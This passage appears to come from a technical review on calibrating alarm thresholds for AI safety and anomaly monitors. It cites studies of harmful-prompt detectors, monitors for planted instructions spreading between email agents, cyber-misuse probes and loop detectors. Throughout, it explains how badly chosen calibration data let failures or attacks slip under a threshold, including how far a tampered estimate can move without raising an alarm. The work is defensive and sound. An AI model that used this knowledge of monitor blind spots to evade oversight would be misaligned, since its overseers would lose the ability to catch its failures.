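The detector Binoculars compares how two language models rate the same passage, and its mean score on human text hardly changed with length. A 5% threshold set at 200 tokens flagged 16.7% of human passages with 50 tokens and 29.4% of those with ten. For ten tokens, the formula predicts 36%, while a normal curve fitted to the actual scores gives 29%, which suggests that scores on short passages spread out less than the formula assumes. A second detector used the average log-likelihood that GPT-2 assigned to each token. Its mean on human text fell from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at ten, since a model has little context for predicting the first words of a passage.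 As passages got shorter, the mean score moved below the threshold faster than the scores spread out, so the 5% threshold flagged only 1.0% of short passages. Both detectors were tested on the same human texts, and their calibration data lacked the same lengths, so the difference in false alarms came from the score each one used.

### Too few templates or runs

A calibration set can be large and still be narrow if its examples all come from a few sources. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) found this with DonkeyRail, a monitor for agents that write emails. It checks how closely a reply matches the records the agent retrieved, in order to catch planted instructions that one agent copies and passes on to the next. Its score runs from 0 to 1 and combines three standard measures of text overlap. Legitimate replies can also overlap with the records, for instance when a user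 asks for a quotation.

Xiao gave the agent four legitimate tasks: acknowledging a meeting, quoting a record, paraphrasing it and reusing it as a template. Each task had six request templates with eight records per template, for a total of 192 calibration replies. Another 192 replies, used for testing, covered the same tasks with new request templates and differently formatted records. Xiao set the threshold just above the fourth-highest calibration score, so that at most three calibration replies, or 1.6%, could raise an alarm. None did, so the four highest scores must have been tied.

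The threshold flagged 15 of 192 test replies (7.81%) when the agent ran on the model gpt-6-luna and 69 of 192 (35.94%) when it ran on gpt-6.1-sol. New request wording and record formats were enough to cause these flags, without any new kind of task.

In an earlier run, Xiao used the same three request templates for calibration and testing and changed only the individual records. The calibrated threshold raised no false alarms on the test replies. An operator who splits examples at random would get a similar test, with every template on both sides of the split, and would conclude that the threshold transfers. However, the later run changed the templates and record formats and added the paraphrasing task all at once, so the share of false alarms due to each change is unknown.

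This monitor may have been especially fragile because of where its scores fell. The calibrated threshold in the earlier run was 0.99998, because word-for-word quotations cluster at the very top of the scale, where small differences in formatting could decide which replies cross the threshold. The high threshold also reduced detections. With gpt-6-luna, 19 replies in the later run passed a planted instruction on to two further agents. DonkeyRail caught 11 of them at its default threshold of 0.5, which also flagged 70 of the 192 legitimate replies. At the calibrated threshold, it caught only one and still missed the false alarm target.

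Repeated measurements from a few runs create a similar problem. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) studied models during training rather than after deployment, but also set thresholds from healthy examples. Wang continued training a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and computed five statistics of its hidden states every ten steps. Most of these statistics describe how evenly the hidden states spread over the available directions. A monitor much like Dubey's agent monitor kept running totals of how far the statistics rose above or fell below their healthy averages.

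Wang used three healthy runs with the same recipe and different random seeds, setting the thresholds on two and testing the monitor on the third for 600 steps. Each run served once as the test. The monitor raised a false alarm on all three held-out runs, at steps 60, 460 and 450, even though the thresholds were 12 to 20 standard deviations.

Such high thresholds failed because healthy runs differed from each other by more than the noise within any one of them. One statistic, which estimates how many directions the hidden states effectively use, started at 814.2 in one run and at 812.9 and 813.1 in the other two. Its standard deviation within runs was only 0.5, so the first run started about 2.4 standard deviations above the average of the others. At each measurement, the monitor subtracts an allowance of 0.5 standard deviations from the gap and adds the rest to a running total. If the gap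 persists, the total grows by 1.9 each time and passes 12 at the seventh measurement, which roughly matches the false alarm at step 60. Measuring the two calibration runs more often would have given a more precise estimate of the noise within them, but would not have shown how a third run might differ.

Wang then tried subtracting each run's starting value. That removed one of the three false alarms, but the other two runs still triggered alarms, at steps 140 and 240. A simpler monitor, which tracked the model's prediction error on held-out text, raised no false alarms. Its threshold was three standard deviations above the mean of the same two calibration runs. The same runs can therefore be too narrow a sample for one score but adequate for another.

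Some of the false alarms may have come from sampling error, because two runs are very few for setting the thresholds of ten one-sided tests. Wang simulated 12 statistics that did not differ systematically between runs, with thresholds that gave no false alarms on two calibration series. On 98.5% of new series, at least one of the 12 still raised an alarm. The measured gap between the real runs is direct evidence of a systematic difference, but the experiment cannot show how many of the false alarms came from each cause. On a deployed model, the nearest equivalent to calibrating on two runs would be calibrating on thousands of requests from a single customer or a single week.

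### Narrow sets that cause few false alarms

HiddenDetect on Mistral was the one exception in Tehabsim and colleagues' WildChat results. Its calibration set was as narrow as for the other 19 pairs, but the Dolly threshold flagged only 1.6% of benign WildChat prompts and 2.6% of benign ToxicChat prompts, both below the 5% target. Fewer real messages than curated instructions scored near the top, so calibrating without real messages set the threshold too high. Recalibrating on ToxicChat lowered it and raised detection from 3.7% to 9.4%. The result was still poor, since the recalibrated threshold also flagged 7.2% of benign prompts and the detector's AUROC was only 0.626.

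The actual false-alarm rate can fall far below the target when the calibration set consists of unusually difficult cases. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe that reads a model's hidden states during long agent sessions. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of benign sessions from a collection assembled for cyber misuse detection, which they describe as challenging. The probe flagged 5.44% of new benign sessions from the same collection, but only 0.56% of 3,217 benign sessions of ordinary software development. A stricter threshold with a 1% target flagged 0.09% of the software development sessions.

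Some of these coding sessions ran to a million tokens, and one high score anywhere was enough to flag a session, so they had many chances to cause false alarms. However, legitimate security work resembles misuse far more closely than ordinary coding does, so a threshold calibrated on it is probably one that coding seldom reaches. When Alfano and colleagues tested 750 benign requests about cybersecurity, the 5% threshold flagged 5.73% and the 1% threshold flagged 2.00%. The false alarm rate was closest to its target on requests like those used for calibration, and was below target on the easier coding traffic.

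Whether a missing group is harmless also depends on the monitor's limits. With only an upper limit, low scores never cause false alarms. A band meant to catch repetition loops as well as confusion also has a lower limit, which omitted traffic can cross. According to the normal curves Janga and Zhan fitted to their log-likelihood scores, a band that leaves out 2.5% of 200-token human passages at each end would run from −4.28 to −2.64. Ten-token passages average −5.48, so about 83% of them would fall outside the band, nearly all below it, whereas the upper limit alone flagged 1.0%.

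## Why overly broad calibration data hide failures

A broad calibration set includes variation that is rare or absent in deployment, or gives it too much weight. If that variation scores high, it raises the upper limit. When the limit moves from τ₁ up to τ₂, the monitor stops catching the failures that score between the two, so the detection rate falls by

P(τ₁ < S_f ≤ τ₂),

where S_f is the score of a failure. A band with a lower limit can lose failures at that end in the same way.

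Operators usually notice when a calibration set is too narrow, because they get many false alarms. A set that is too broad makes false alarms rarer, which looks like an improvement unless someone also measures the detection rate.

### Failures that look like healthy work elsewhere

A monitor can give the same score to a failure in one kind of traffic and to healthy work in another. Repetition can be a sign of a loop, for example, but lists and code often repeat themselves for good reasons. De Negri and colleagues used a language-model judge to tell such repetition apart from loops. Human reviewers confirmed 1,000 of the 1,017 responses that the judge had called loops, and most of the other 17 were enumerations or searches that were still making progress.

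The judge could tell from the prompt why a response repeated itself, but a score that only counts repeated phrases doesn't take the prompt into account. If the calibration set contains many long enumerations, their high scores raise the alarm threshold, and a chat response stuck in a loop can then score just as high without triggering the alarm.

*Whetstones* (2026) describes a similar problem in a malware monitor. A Python program that opens a command shell is suspicious, but bash, itself a shell, normally opens others. The monitor scores how improbable each of an event's eight parts is. When it kept only the highest score, one rare but harmless value could hide an anomaly in another part. Setting a separate threshold for each part let the monitor distinguish Python from bash.

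Raising the single threshold reduced false alarms but also shrank the detection margin. At 2.435, the margin was 3.2 times, but 3.75% of benign events raised an alarm. Getting that down to 1% required a threshold of at least 8, where the margin was only 0.98 times and attacks were almost indistinguishable from benign events. Increasing the training data from 87,000 to 436,000 events worked better. It cut the false alarm rate to 1% and left the margin unchanged, because benign scores no longer reached as high.

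Users can differ as much as tasks do. Barman, Chandrashekar and colleagues studied what happens when a company gives every computer the same intrusion-detection settings. In network traces from 350 users, they found that the rare high values that determine a threshold varied greatly between users. A threshold high enough for the heaviest users leaves a lot of room for an attack on a light user's computer to pass as normal activity.

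Uneven false alarm rates can help an operator find groups whose failures the threshold may miss. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) tested seven pre-trained classifiers and found that a single threshold gave very different false alarm rates for different classes of normal input. If one group of users almost never triggers a false alarm, the threshold is probably far above that group's normal scores.

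### Unnoticed failures in the calibration set

Operators may collect calibration examples from live traffic, and silent failures can get in with them. These failures tend to score high, so they raise the very limit that should catch them. In robust statistics, which deals with partly corrupted data, this is known as masking. (A slow failure can have the same effect on a baseline that the monitor keeps updating.)

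Suppose a service handles only chat. As in the earlier example, healthy scores follow N(0,1), failure scores follow N(4,1), and the operator wants to flag 1% of healthy responses. The table shows the effect of leaving some failures in the calibration set.

| Failures in the calibration set | Upper limit | Healthy chat flagged | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1.0% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 2.55 | 0.5% | 93% |
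| 1% | 2.96 | 0.15% | 85% |
| 2% | 4.00 | 0.003% | 50% |
| 5% | 4.84 | under 0.0001% | 20% |

As in the mixture example, the detection rate can't exceed α/w, where w is now the share of hidden failures in the calibration data. With a target α of 1% and 2% hidden failures, the monitor misses at least half of later failures of the same kind, however well the score separates failures from healthy responses.

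The μ + kσ rule can miss every failure if the calibration data also contain failures. Suppose 90 healthy responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ten unnoticed failures all score 10. Including the failures raises the mean to 1 and the standard deviation to 3.15, so the three-standard-deviation limit rises from 3 to 10.4 and none of the failures exceeds it. More extreme failures would also be missed, because they would raise the limit further. Limits based on the median and the median absolute deviation are much harder to distort. If the healthy scores are normally distributed, the equivalent limit in this example is about 3.6.

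Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, worked out when hidden failures have this effect on a quantile threshold. If the calibration set contains n₀ healthy cases and n₁ failures, the false alarm rate is at most

α − [n₁/(n₀ + 1)] · (1 − α − F₁),

where F₁ is the expected share of those failures that score at or below the threshold. The last bracket is positive if failures exceed the threshold more often than the target rate α, as they should with any useful score. The false alarm rate then falls below its target, and the detection rate falls too. In experiments on nine datasets, Bashari and colleagues consistently found false alarm rates below the target.

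Contamination can also cause false alarms. If the failures in the calibration data score lower than healthy cases, they pull the upper limit down. Loops would do this to a monitor that has only an upper limit on entropy, because their entropy is close to zero.

Even careful labelling can leave failures among the healthy examples. De Negri and colleagues count a response as healthy if it loops for a while but ends before the length limit. An alarm on such a response counts as a false alarm, so fewer truly healthy responses can raise one before the false alarm allowance is used up. De Negri and colleagues point out that this makes their false alarm rates conservative. It also makes the thresholds higher than they would be with cleaner labels.

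Deleting the highest scores from the calibration set can remove failures, but it can also set the alarm limit too low. Suppose the set contains no failures, and the operator deletes the top 1% of scores before taking the 99th percentile of the rest. Only 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, of healthy scores then lie below the limit, so the false alarm rate doubles from 1% to about 2%. Bashari and colleagues found that this kind of trimming inflated the false alarm rate on a dataset with 5% contamination. Their method has people label a limited number of the highest-scoring examples, perhaps 50, and removes only the confirmed failures.

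### Healthy scores at the top of the scale

If more than a fraction α of healthy examples already have the highest possible score, a quantile threshold must equal that score, and nothing can exceed it. This problem, called saturation, can disable a monitor almost entirely.

De Negri and colleagues ran into it when they used the model's confidence to detect loops. They averaged entropy over the last S tokens and turned the average into a score,

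s = 1/(1 + average entropy),

which approaches 1 when the model is nearly certain of every token. They allowed 1% of healthy responses to raise an alarm, and one high score anywhere in a response was enough. On the Apertus model, the monitor flagged practically none of the tokens inside loops when the window was 8 tokens long. It flagged 1.8% with a window of 64 and 67% with a window of 256. A healthy response can easily contain eight predictable tokens in a row, for instance when it copies a formula, but it is less likely to stay that predictable for 256.

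A score based on repetition changed even more abruptly with window length. It measured the share of tokens in a window that had occurred among the 128 tokens before them. With a window of 128 tokens, the monitor flagged almost no loop tokens on any of the three models. With a window of 256, it flagged 43% of them on Apertus, 31% on Llama and 63% on Mistral. But a longer window did not always help. On Llama, the entropy score flagged at most 3.5% of loop tokens at any window length.

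Legitimate quotations caused a similar problem for DonkeyRail, the email monitor. In the earlier of Xiao's two runs, these quotations pushed the threshold almost to 1, and DonkeyRail missed all 13 replies that had spread a planted instruction.

Broad calibration data can cause saturation. If every response in a group has the maximum score, adding that group disables a monitor with a 1% target, even if the group makes up only 2% of the set. If the group never appears in deployment, removing it restores the lower threshold. But if the high scores come from real traffic, removing them brings the false alarms back, and the operator needs a different score. The longer windows helped De Negri and colleagues because they changed the score.

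### What a higher limit costs

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured how much detection depends on the source of the calibration examples. Karne set the thresholds of seven monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 benign prompts from WildChat, then reset them using prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations, with the same filters applied. Both times, Karne tested the monitors on the same 344 harmful requests, all of which the protected model had answered.

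The LMSYS thresholds were higher. They flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat prompts, and every monitor missed more harmful requests.

| Monitor | Missed with WildChat threshold | Missed with LMSYS threshold |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 162 of 344 | 270 of 344 |
| Qwen3Guard | 245 of 344 | 330 of 344 |
| Latent Guard | 261 of 344 | 283 of 344 |

The detection rate fell from 53% to 22% for gpt-oss-safeguard and from 29% to 4% for Qwen3Guard. For a service with 50,000 normal requests a day and traffic like WildChat, the LMSYS thresholds would reduce false alarms from about 500 a day to between 100 and 250. The operator would lose detection to get below the 500 false alarms it had already accepted.

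The figures for gpt-oss-safeguard are less certain than the others. Its scores cluster so close to 1 that numerical noise determines some of its verdicts, and Karne took a majority vote over three runs.

This comparison shows the harm of calibrating on the wrong pool, but that pool, LMSYS, was not clearly broader than WildChat. Karne calls LMSYS harder, meaning that more of its benign prompts score high. Its prompts were less varied in language, with 79% in English, compared with 46% for WildChat. The limit depends on how many of a pool's examples score near the top, so a pool can raise it without covering more kinds of traffic.

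### How large a fault fits inside the band

Another way to judge a wide band is by the size of the fault it can hide. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) does this for language-model agents that schedule machine maintenance. A separate model estimates a machine's remaining life from its sensors, and the agent acts on the estimate. ConfGuard compares each estimate with that machine's recent history. Remaining life should never rise, and it should fall by no more than one cycle for each cycle of use. If an estimate departs from this pattern by more than a calibrated tolerance, a person takes over the decision.

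Suppose a fault or an attack shifts the estimate by Δ. ConfGuard raises an alarm only if

Δ > m + τ,

where m is the distance from the undisturbed estimate to the edge of the range that the machine's history allows, and τ is the calibrated tolerance. A shift of up to m + τ stays inside the band. This gives the operator a figure in cycles or days to compare with the smallest fault that matters.

Arunkumar and colleagues simulated fleets of machines to see how noise changes this room for error. They calculated how often someone tampering with the sensors could make a healthy machine appear to need immediate maintenance without triggering an alarm. When the estimates had a typical error of 13 cycles and changed smoothly, this was possible for 4.9% of readings from healthy machines. With a typical error of 20 cycles and less smooth estimates, it was possible for 26.6%. The target false alarm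 rate was 5% in both cases, but the actual rate was 4.6% in the first and 3.1% in the second, so an operator watching only false alarms would have thought the noisier fleet was doing slightly better.

They attribute the difference to the poorer estimates, not the calibration method. The difference is evidence of the harm a wide band does, regardless of why it is wide.

Data from an air-supply unit on the Porto metro gave a more worrying result. The tolerance was 2.5 days, but the unit needs urgent maintenance when it has less than two days left. For 18.3% of 101 critical readings, an attacker could have made the unit appear to need no maintenance without raising an alarm. This percentage is rough because the data covered only two failures, but an operator could have seen before using the monitor that the tolerance exceeded the two-day limit.

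### Experiments that change breadth itself

No published experiment appears to have tested a monitor of language-model failures on the same failures while varying only the breadth of its calibration set. Karne kept the monitor and the failures the same, but swapped one source of prompts for another.

The closest test concerns watermarks, hidden statistical signals that let a detector recognise a model's text. Here the normal cases are texts without the watermark, and a false alarm occurs when the detector attributes one of them to the watermarked model. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) compares a threshold calibrated only on the unmarked model's own text with one calibrated on that text plus human writing, text from another family of models, and text from a harmlessly fine-tuned version of the model.

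On the OLMoE model, the single-source threshold flagged about 0.9% of the model's own text, close to the 1% target. But it flagged 4.7% of human writing, 4.1% of the other family's text and 4.5% of the fine-tuned model's text. Calibrating on all four sources raised the threshold and kept the flag rate for each near 1%. *WoE Wrote It?* calls the resulting reduction in detection modest. The source with the highest scores differed between versions of the watermarked model, so no single source could have replaced the four.

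This tests breadth directly, but the extra sources were all kinds of text that the detector might receive in deployment. It does not show what happens when the added variation is irrelevant to deployment, which should be the most harmful case.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) provide more indirect evidence in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to use a faulty rule when it contained Bob. A detector learned the normal pattern from hidden states on Alice prompts, then scored new prompts by their distance from it, relative to the spread of the normal examples. The same deviation therefore gets a lower score when the normal examples vary more.

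Johnston and colleagues then replaced the two names with 16 names of each kind. On every task except modular addition, detection was no better than before, and on many it was much worse. The greater variety may have widened the normal pattern. Another possibility is that the new names removed a clue, because with only two names the detector could score well by checking whether a prompt said Alice. The experiment changed the anomalies as well as the normal data, and it measured AUROC, which does not depend on any threshold.

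### When broad data are the right choice

Broad calibration data is a mistake only if it includes variation that doesn't belong in the deployment distribution. The real messages that lowered detection in Tehabsim and colleagues' tests were the kind that users send.

Suppose creative writing in the three-group example makes up 5% of actual traffic. A limit of 3.35, calibrated without creative writing, would flag 74% of healthy creative responses and raise the overall false alarm rate to 4.7%. Including creative writing in the calibration data cuts the detection of faulty chat to 20%, as calculated earlier, but it is still correct because it gives the 1% false alarm rate that the operator chose. Detection is low because the score does not separate faulty chat from healthy fiction.

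Pooling may also do no harm if the score already allows for the differences between conditions. Arunkumar and colleagues tested ConfGuard on simulated engines with six operating conditions. They expected a separate interval width for each condition to help, but an attacker could exploit 3.9% of readings from healthy engines with separate widths and 3.8% with a pooled one. ConfGuard compares each engine with its own past, so differences between conditions had little effect.

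A broad calibration set also hides fewer failures when faulty responses score far above normal ones. If faulty chat responses averaged 10 instead of 4, even the threshold of 5.88 from the equal-thirds calibration set would catch more than 99.9% of them. De Negri and colleagues found a similar contrast on Llama when they tightened the false alarm target from 10% to 1%, which raises the threshold as a broad calibration set would. The detection rate fell from 99% to 19% for the entropy score, but only from 100% to 97% for a probe on the model's hidden states.

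The probe's alarms still came later at the higher threshold, which its detection rate does not show. At the 10% target, 72% of its first alarms came before the loop began, and the median alarm was 368 tokens early. At the 1% target, only 18% came before the loop, and the median alarm was 250 tokens late. The higher threshold could be acceptable to an operator who only needs to know that a response has failed, but its alarms usually come too late for one who wants to stop the response before it starts to loop.

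## How many examples a threshold needs, and what counts as one

A calibration set with the same mix as deployment can still give a poor threshold if it is too small, and so can a very large set drawn from the wrong traffic. In both cases the realised false alarm rate differs from the nominal one, but collecting more of the same examples fixes only the first problem.

### When the limit is the highest healthy score

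Some monitors put the limit at the highest score in the calibration set. Suppose the set contains N healthy scores and a new healthy case arrives from the same source. If no scores tie, only one of the N + 1 equally likely places for the new score is above the limit, so the new case exceeds it with probability

1/(N + 1).

The false alarm rate is 1% with 99 examples and 0.1% with 999, so the operator sets it by deciding how many examples to collect, perhaps without realising it.

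Moon, Kim and Pyeon measured this effect in intrusion detection in *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026). The detectors they studied score the processes, files and network connections on a computer, and some use the highest score from a healthy validation period as the alarm threshold. Moon and colleagues took one trained detector and changed only the number of validation items. With all 111,331 items from the validation day, the detector raised 2 false alarms among 281,585 test items. They then drew 500 of the validation items at random, reset the threshold, and repeated this 100 times. The median number of false alarms rose to 464, and the middle half of the draws gave between 203 and 869.

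The formula predicts about 2.5 false alarms with the full day and an average of 562 with 500 items. The median should be lower, about 390, because a few draws with very low limits raise the average. Sample size therefore accounts for most of the increase.

### How far the true rate can stray

Operators more often put the limit at the r-th highest of m healthy scores, which gives an average false alarm rate of r/(m + 1). *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) explains that this average is over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. The limit from any one set has its own true rate, q, which can be higher or lower.

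To see how much q varies, consider the top 2% of all healthy scores. If at least r of the m examples fall in that top 2%, the r-th highest does too, and the limit flags at most 2% of healthy cases. If the examples are independent, the number that fall there follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads 2% of the time. The same reasoning works for any share x:

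P(q ≤ x) = P(Binomial(m, x) ≥ r).

This makes q follow a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters r and m − r + 1. If scores tie, q can only be lower, provided that only scores above the limit raise an alarm.

In the first worked example, the threshold was the 990th of 1,000 scores, which is the 11th highest. The false-alarm rate averages 1.1% across possible calibration sets, but for 95% of them it lies between about 0.55% and 1.8%. At 50,000 normal responses a day, that is about 275 to 900 false alarms.

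The relative spread of the true rate is about 1/√r, where r is the number of calibration scores at or beyond the limit. *FARE* (2026), on detecting image services that secretly substitute another model, gives figures for 10,000 scores. For a nominal rate of 0.5%, the limit is the 50th highest score, and the true rate has a 95% range of 0.371% to 0.647%. For a nominal rate of 0.1%, the limit is the 10th highest score, and the range is 0.048% to 0.171%, with the top more than three times the bottom.

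To avoid such uncertain limits, *IdeaLens* (2026), on detecting AI-generated ideas in long texts, sets a threshold only if at least 25 calibration examples are expected to exceed it. With 80,000 human-written documents, this allows targets down to about 0.03% overall, or 0.25% for any one of the eight document formats, which have 10,000 examples each. Even at the minimum of 25, the 95% range runs from about 0.65 to 1.43 times the average rate.

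### The smallest set that can support a guarantee

An operator may want some assurance that the true rate is at or below the target α, even if the calibration set was an unlucky draw. Let δ be the acceptable chance that the true rate exceeds α, such as 5% for 95% confidence. Gao picks the largest r for which P(q ≤ α) is at least 1 − δ, which gives the lowest threshold that meets the guarantee.

The strictest choice is r = 1, the highest score. Its true rate is above α only if none of the m examples falls in the top α of healthy scores, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ. Requiring this to be at most δ gives the minimum sample:

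m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For a 5% target at 95% confidence, log 0.05 / log 0.95 is 58.4, so the operator needs 59 independent examples.

| Target false alarm rate | Examples needed at 90% confidence | Examples needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most α with 95% confidence takes at least roughly 3/α examples. With fewer, no score in the set can serve as a threshold that meets the guarantee. Deng (2026) reports in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* that with 150 examples and a 1% target, even the highest score gives only 78% confidence.

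A limit set with only the minimum number of examples misses more failures than one set with a larger sample. In the service that handles only chat, healthy scores follow N(0,1) and failures follow N(4,1), so the ideal 1% limit is 2.33 and catches 95% of failures. With 299 examples, the guaranteed limit is the highest score, typically about 2.83, which catches 88%. With 3,000 examples, the operator can use the 21st highest score, about 2.46, which catches 94%.

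A guaranteed threshold therefore tends to flag fewer healthy cases than its target, especially when the calibration set is small. Deng tested this on factory images of products, with 150 healthy images for calibration and a 10% target. The threshold was the ninth highest calibration score, which healthy images exceed 6.0% of the time on average. Across nine combinations of detector and imaging method, the realised rates averaged 4.8% to 6.8%. On a second dataset, Deng used three calibration sets with each of two detectors, and one of the six thresholds flagged 12.3% of healthy images. The guarantee allows a threshold to exceed the target rate in about 3% of calibration sets.

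### What counts as one example

These calculations count independent cases. Each case must be one alarm unit, the unit in which the operator counts false alarms, such as a message, a task or a week of use. A threshold set on single messages does not control the false alarm rate for tasks.

If a monitor flags 5% of healthy messages (the message rate) and a task contains ten messages with independent scores, a healthy task has a 40.1% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of raising at least one alarm (the task rate). With 20 messages, the chance is 64.2%. Scores within a task are rarely independent, and Gao shows that the task rate can't be calculated from the message rate alone. With ten messages, the task rate can be anywhere from 5%, if every task with a false alarm has all ten messages flagged, to 50%, if no task has more than one false alarm.

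The simplest remedy is to set the threshold using only the highest score from each healthy task, as Dubey did with agent episodes. This needs no assumption about how messages within a task are related. An operator could instead lower the false-alarm rate per message to 0.51%, which gives 5% per task if the ten messages are independent. This saves almost no data, because a 0.51% target needs 585 messages at 95% confidence, and the 59 ten-message tasks needed for the first method contain 590.

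*Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) calibrates a detector for signals hidden in generated text on 16,384 outputs in 512 groups. The threshold is the highest of the 512 group maxima, so the chance of a false detection for a new group is at most 1/513. Counting single outputs would suggest a much lower limit of 1/16,385.

The right unit depends on what a false alarm interrupts. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) warns operators when an agent is likely to fail, so it counts false alarms per successful run. If a person reviews each alarm and the budget is one alarm a week, the unit is a week of traffic, and a year of logs contains only 52 examples. The unit also has to stay the same length. Moon and colleagues point out that their detectors keep each item's highest score over time, so a threshold set on a short period may be too low for a longer one.

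Related examples can also make a set look larger than it is. Deng advises against counting correlated images from the same batch as separate examples. The 192 calibration replies for Xiao's email monitor came from only 24 request templates. If replies to the same template get similar scores, the set is closer to 24 examples than 192, and 24 is too few to guarantee even a 10% rate at 95% confidence.

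Gao ran into this limit on ST-WebAgentBench, where an agent carries out tasks in business software through a web browser. The test data alone contained 2,237 scored steps, but each task template counted as one example, and only 23 healthy templates were available for calibration. Setting the threshold at the highest of 23 scores keeps the true false alarm rate below 10% with 91% confidence, short of the 95% Gao required. No threshold qualified for either the 5% or the 10% target, so the monitor raised no alarms. Gao recorded this as an abstention because a false alarm rate of zero is uninformative when the monitor is effectively off.

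Whether Gao's 23 templates were enough depends partly on the chosen confidence level. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) uses 90% confidence, where 22 examples are enough for a 10% target. At that level, Gao's templates would have barely qualified, with the limit set at their highest score.

### What conformal risk control adds

Schirmer and colleagues set thresholds with conformal risk control, which corrects for the size of the calibration set. Their alarm unit is a whole output, such as a mathematical solution or a conversation, and an alarm at any step counts as one false alarm. They choose the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

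(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of healthy calibration outputs and k is how many of them the threshold flags. The extra 1 treats the next healthy output as if it were certain to raise an alarm. With 1,000 outputs and a 1% target, k can be at most nine, which is why the correction moves the threshold from the 990th score to the 991st.

This guarantees a false alarm rate of at most α on average over calibration sets. It needs only 19 examples for a 5% target, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%, about a third as many as a guarantee with 95% confidence. However, the false alarm rate of any single threshold may exceed the target. Huang and colleagues note the same limitation in their 10% false alarm budget.

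Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter version that keeps the rate below α for all but a share δ of calibration sets. Both versions met their guarantees on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations. The version that limits only the average rate caught more wrong solutions because its thresholds were less conservative.

The method can also limit missed failures, because it works for any error rate that only rises or only falls as the threshold increases. The operator then needs labelled failures in the calibration data, and the method no longer controls the false alarm rate. When Schirmer and colleagues required few missed failures on the mathematical problems, the false alarm rate was high.

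### Why more data cannot repair the wrong mix

Conformal risk control, the Beta bound and the minimum sample sizes all assume that the calibration data and live traffic come from the same distribution. Schirmer and colleagues' experiments never set a threshold on one dataset and apply it to another. Gao's results include a case where the assumption appears to fail. The table shows the hidden-state probes at a 10% target. The average rate is r/(m + 1), and the upper bound has 95% confidence.

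| What the probe predicts | Healthy calibration units | Limit | Average rate | Upper bound | Realised rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 69 | 3rd highest | 4.3% | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| Whether the model will refuse (requests not seen in training) | 372 | 28th highest | 7.5% | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction (AgentDojo) | 100 | 5th highest | 5.0% | 8.9% | 18.7% |

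On AgentDojo, a test environment for agents that use tools, each security case counted as one example. The agent attempted each case ten times, and the case's score was the highest from its safe attempts. The threshold should have flagged about four of the 75 test cases on average, but it flagged 14. A second monitor, which combined the probe with information from the visible text, flagged 15.

Gao calculated that 14 or more false alarms would occur 0.17% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. This accounts for chance variation in both sets, so sample size is an unlikely explanation. However, the calculation assumes that the cases are independent, and the true probability would be higher if several cases involved the same user task.

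Comparing calibration sets of equal size can also separate the two errors. Tehabsim and colleagues used this method to show that the source of their curated prompts mattered more than the number of prompts. Moon and colleagues found a mismatch by looking at the false alarms. On one computer, the validation data contained only 70 network connections. In the test period, connections absent from the training data caused 8,496 of the detector's 10,340 false alarms. The sample-size experiment used a different detector, so we cannot tell from the two results which problem is more common.

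More data from the wrong source can increase false alarms. In the three-group example, a limit calibrated on chat alone flagged 6.8% of normal traffic because the calibration data left out coding. That figure is for unlimited chat data. With only 299 chat responses, the operator must set the limit at the highest score to guarantee a rate of at most 1% on chat. That score is typically 2.83, which flags about 2.9% of normal traffic. As the operator adds chat responses, the limit that meets the guarantee falls towards 2.33, and the share of normal traffic flagged rises towards 6.8%. The guarantee remains valid, but only for chat.

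## Sampling and reweighting data to match deployment

If the calibration data has the wrong mix of examples, the operator has to either collect examples in the proportions that occur in deployment or weight the existing ones to match those proportions.

### Defining the population

Matching calibration data to deployment starts with a written description of the cases the monitor will score. It lists the product, the languages, the lengths of prompts and responses, the tools the model can call, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and the model version. A change in any of these can shift normal scores, so examples collected under an older system prompt or model version may no longer represent normal operation.

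The settings used to run the model belong in the description too. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) measured the effects of temperature and quantization on eight small language models. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most likely tokens, and quantization stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The models answered multiple-choice questions, and the score was one minus the probability a model gave to the correct answer. The threshold was set so that 10% of scores should exceed it. When calibration and deployment used the same settings, 9.8% did. When the threshold came from one of the 11 other combinations of settings, 36.1% exceeded it on average and 49.2% in the worst case, even though the questions and models stayed the same.

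Most of the failures occurred at low temperatures. A low temperature leaves almost no probability for a correct answer that the model doesn't favour, which probably pushed more scores close to 1. On other models and question sets, the same kind of change did little harm or made the threshold too high, so an operator can't apply a standard correction. Entropy is just as sensitive to these settings, and Memoli Buffa and Del Corro advise retraining an entropy monitor whenever the serving configuration changes.

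*Inference Validation for Regulated AI* (Akre, Bobalo and Dobbali, 2026) describes how the software company MasterControl tests the speed of its language-model servers. It recommends test data that match production as closely as possible, or else a statement of what the data do not cover. No calibration set covers all deployment traffic, so each one needs a similar statement to keep people from later using a threshold calibrated on chats for agent sessions.

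### Drawing the sample

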